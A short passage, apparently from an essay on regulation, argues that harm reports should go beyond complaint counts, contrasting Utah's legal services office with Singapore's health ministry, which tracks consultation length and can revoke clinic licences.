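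Harm reports are useful if they cover more than complaints. Utah's office for legal services published complaint figures, which miss customers who never realise they received bad advice. Singapore's health ministry had more revealing data on the length of consultations, and could revoke a clinic's licence without waiting for patients to complain.
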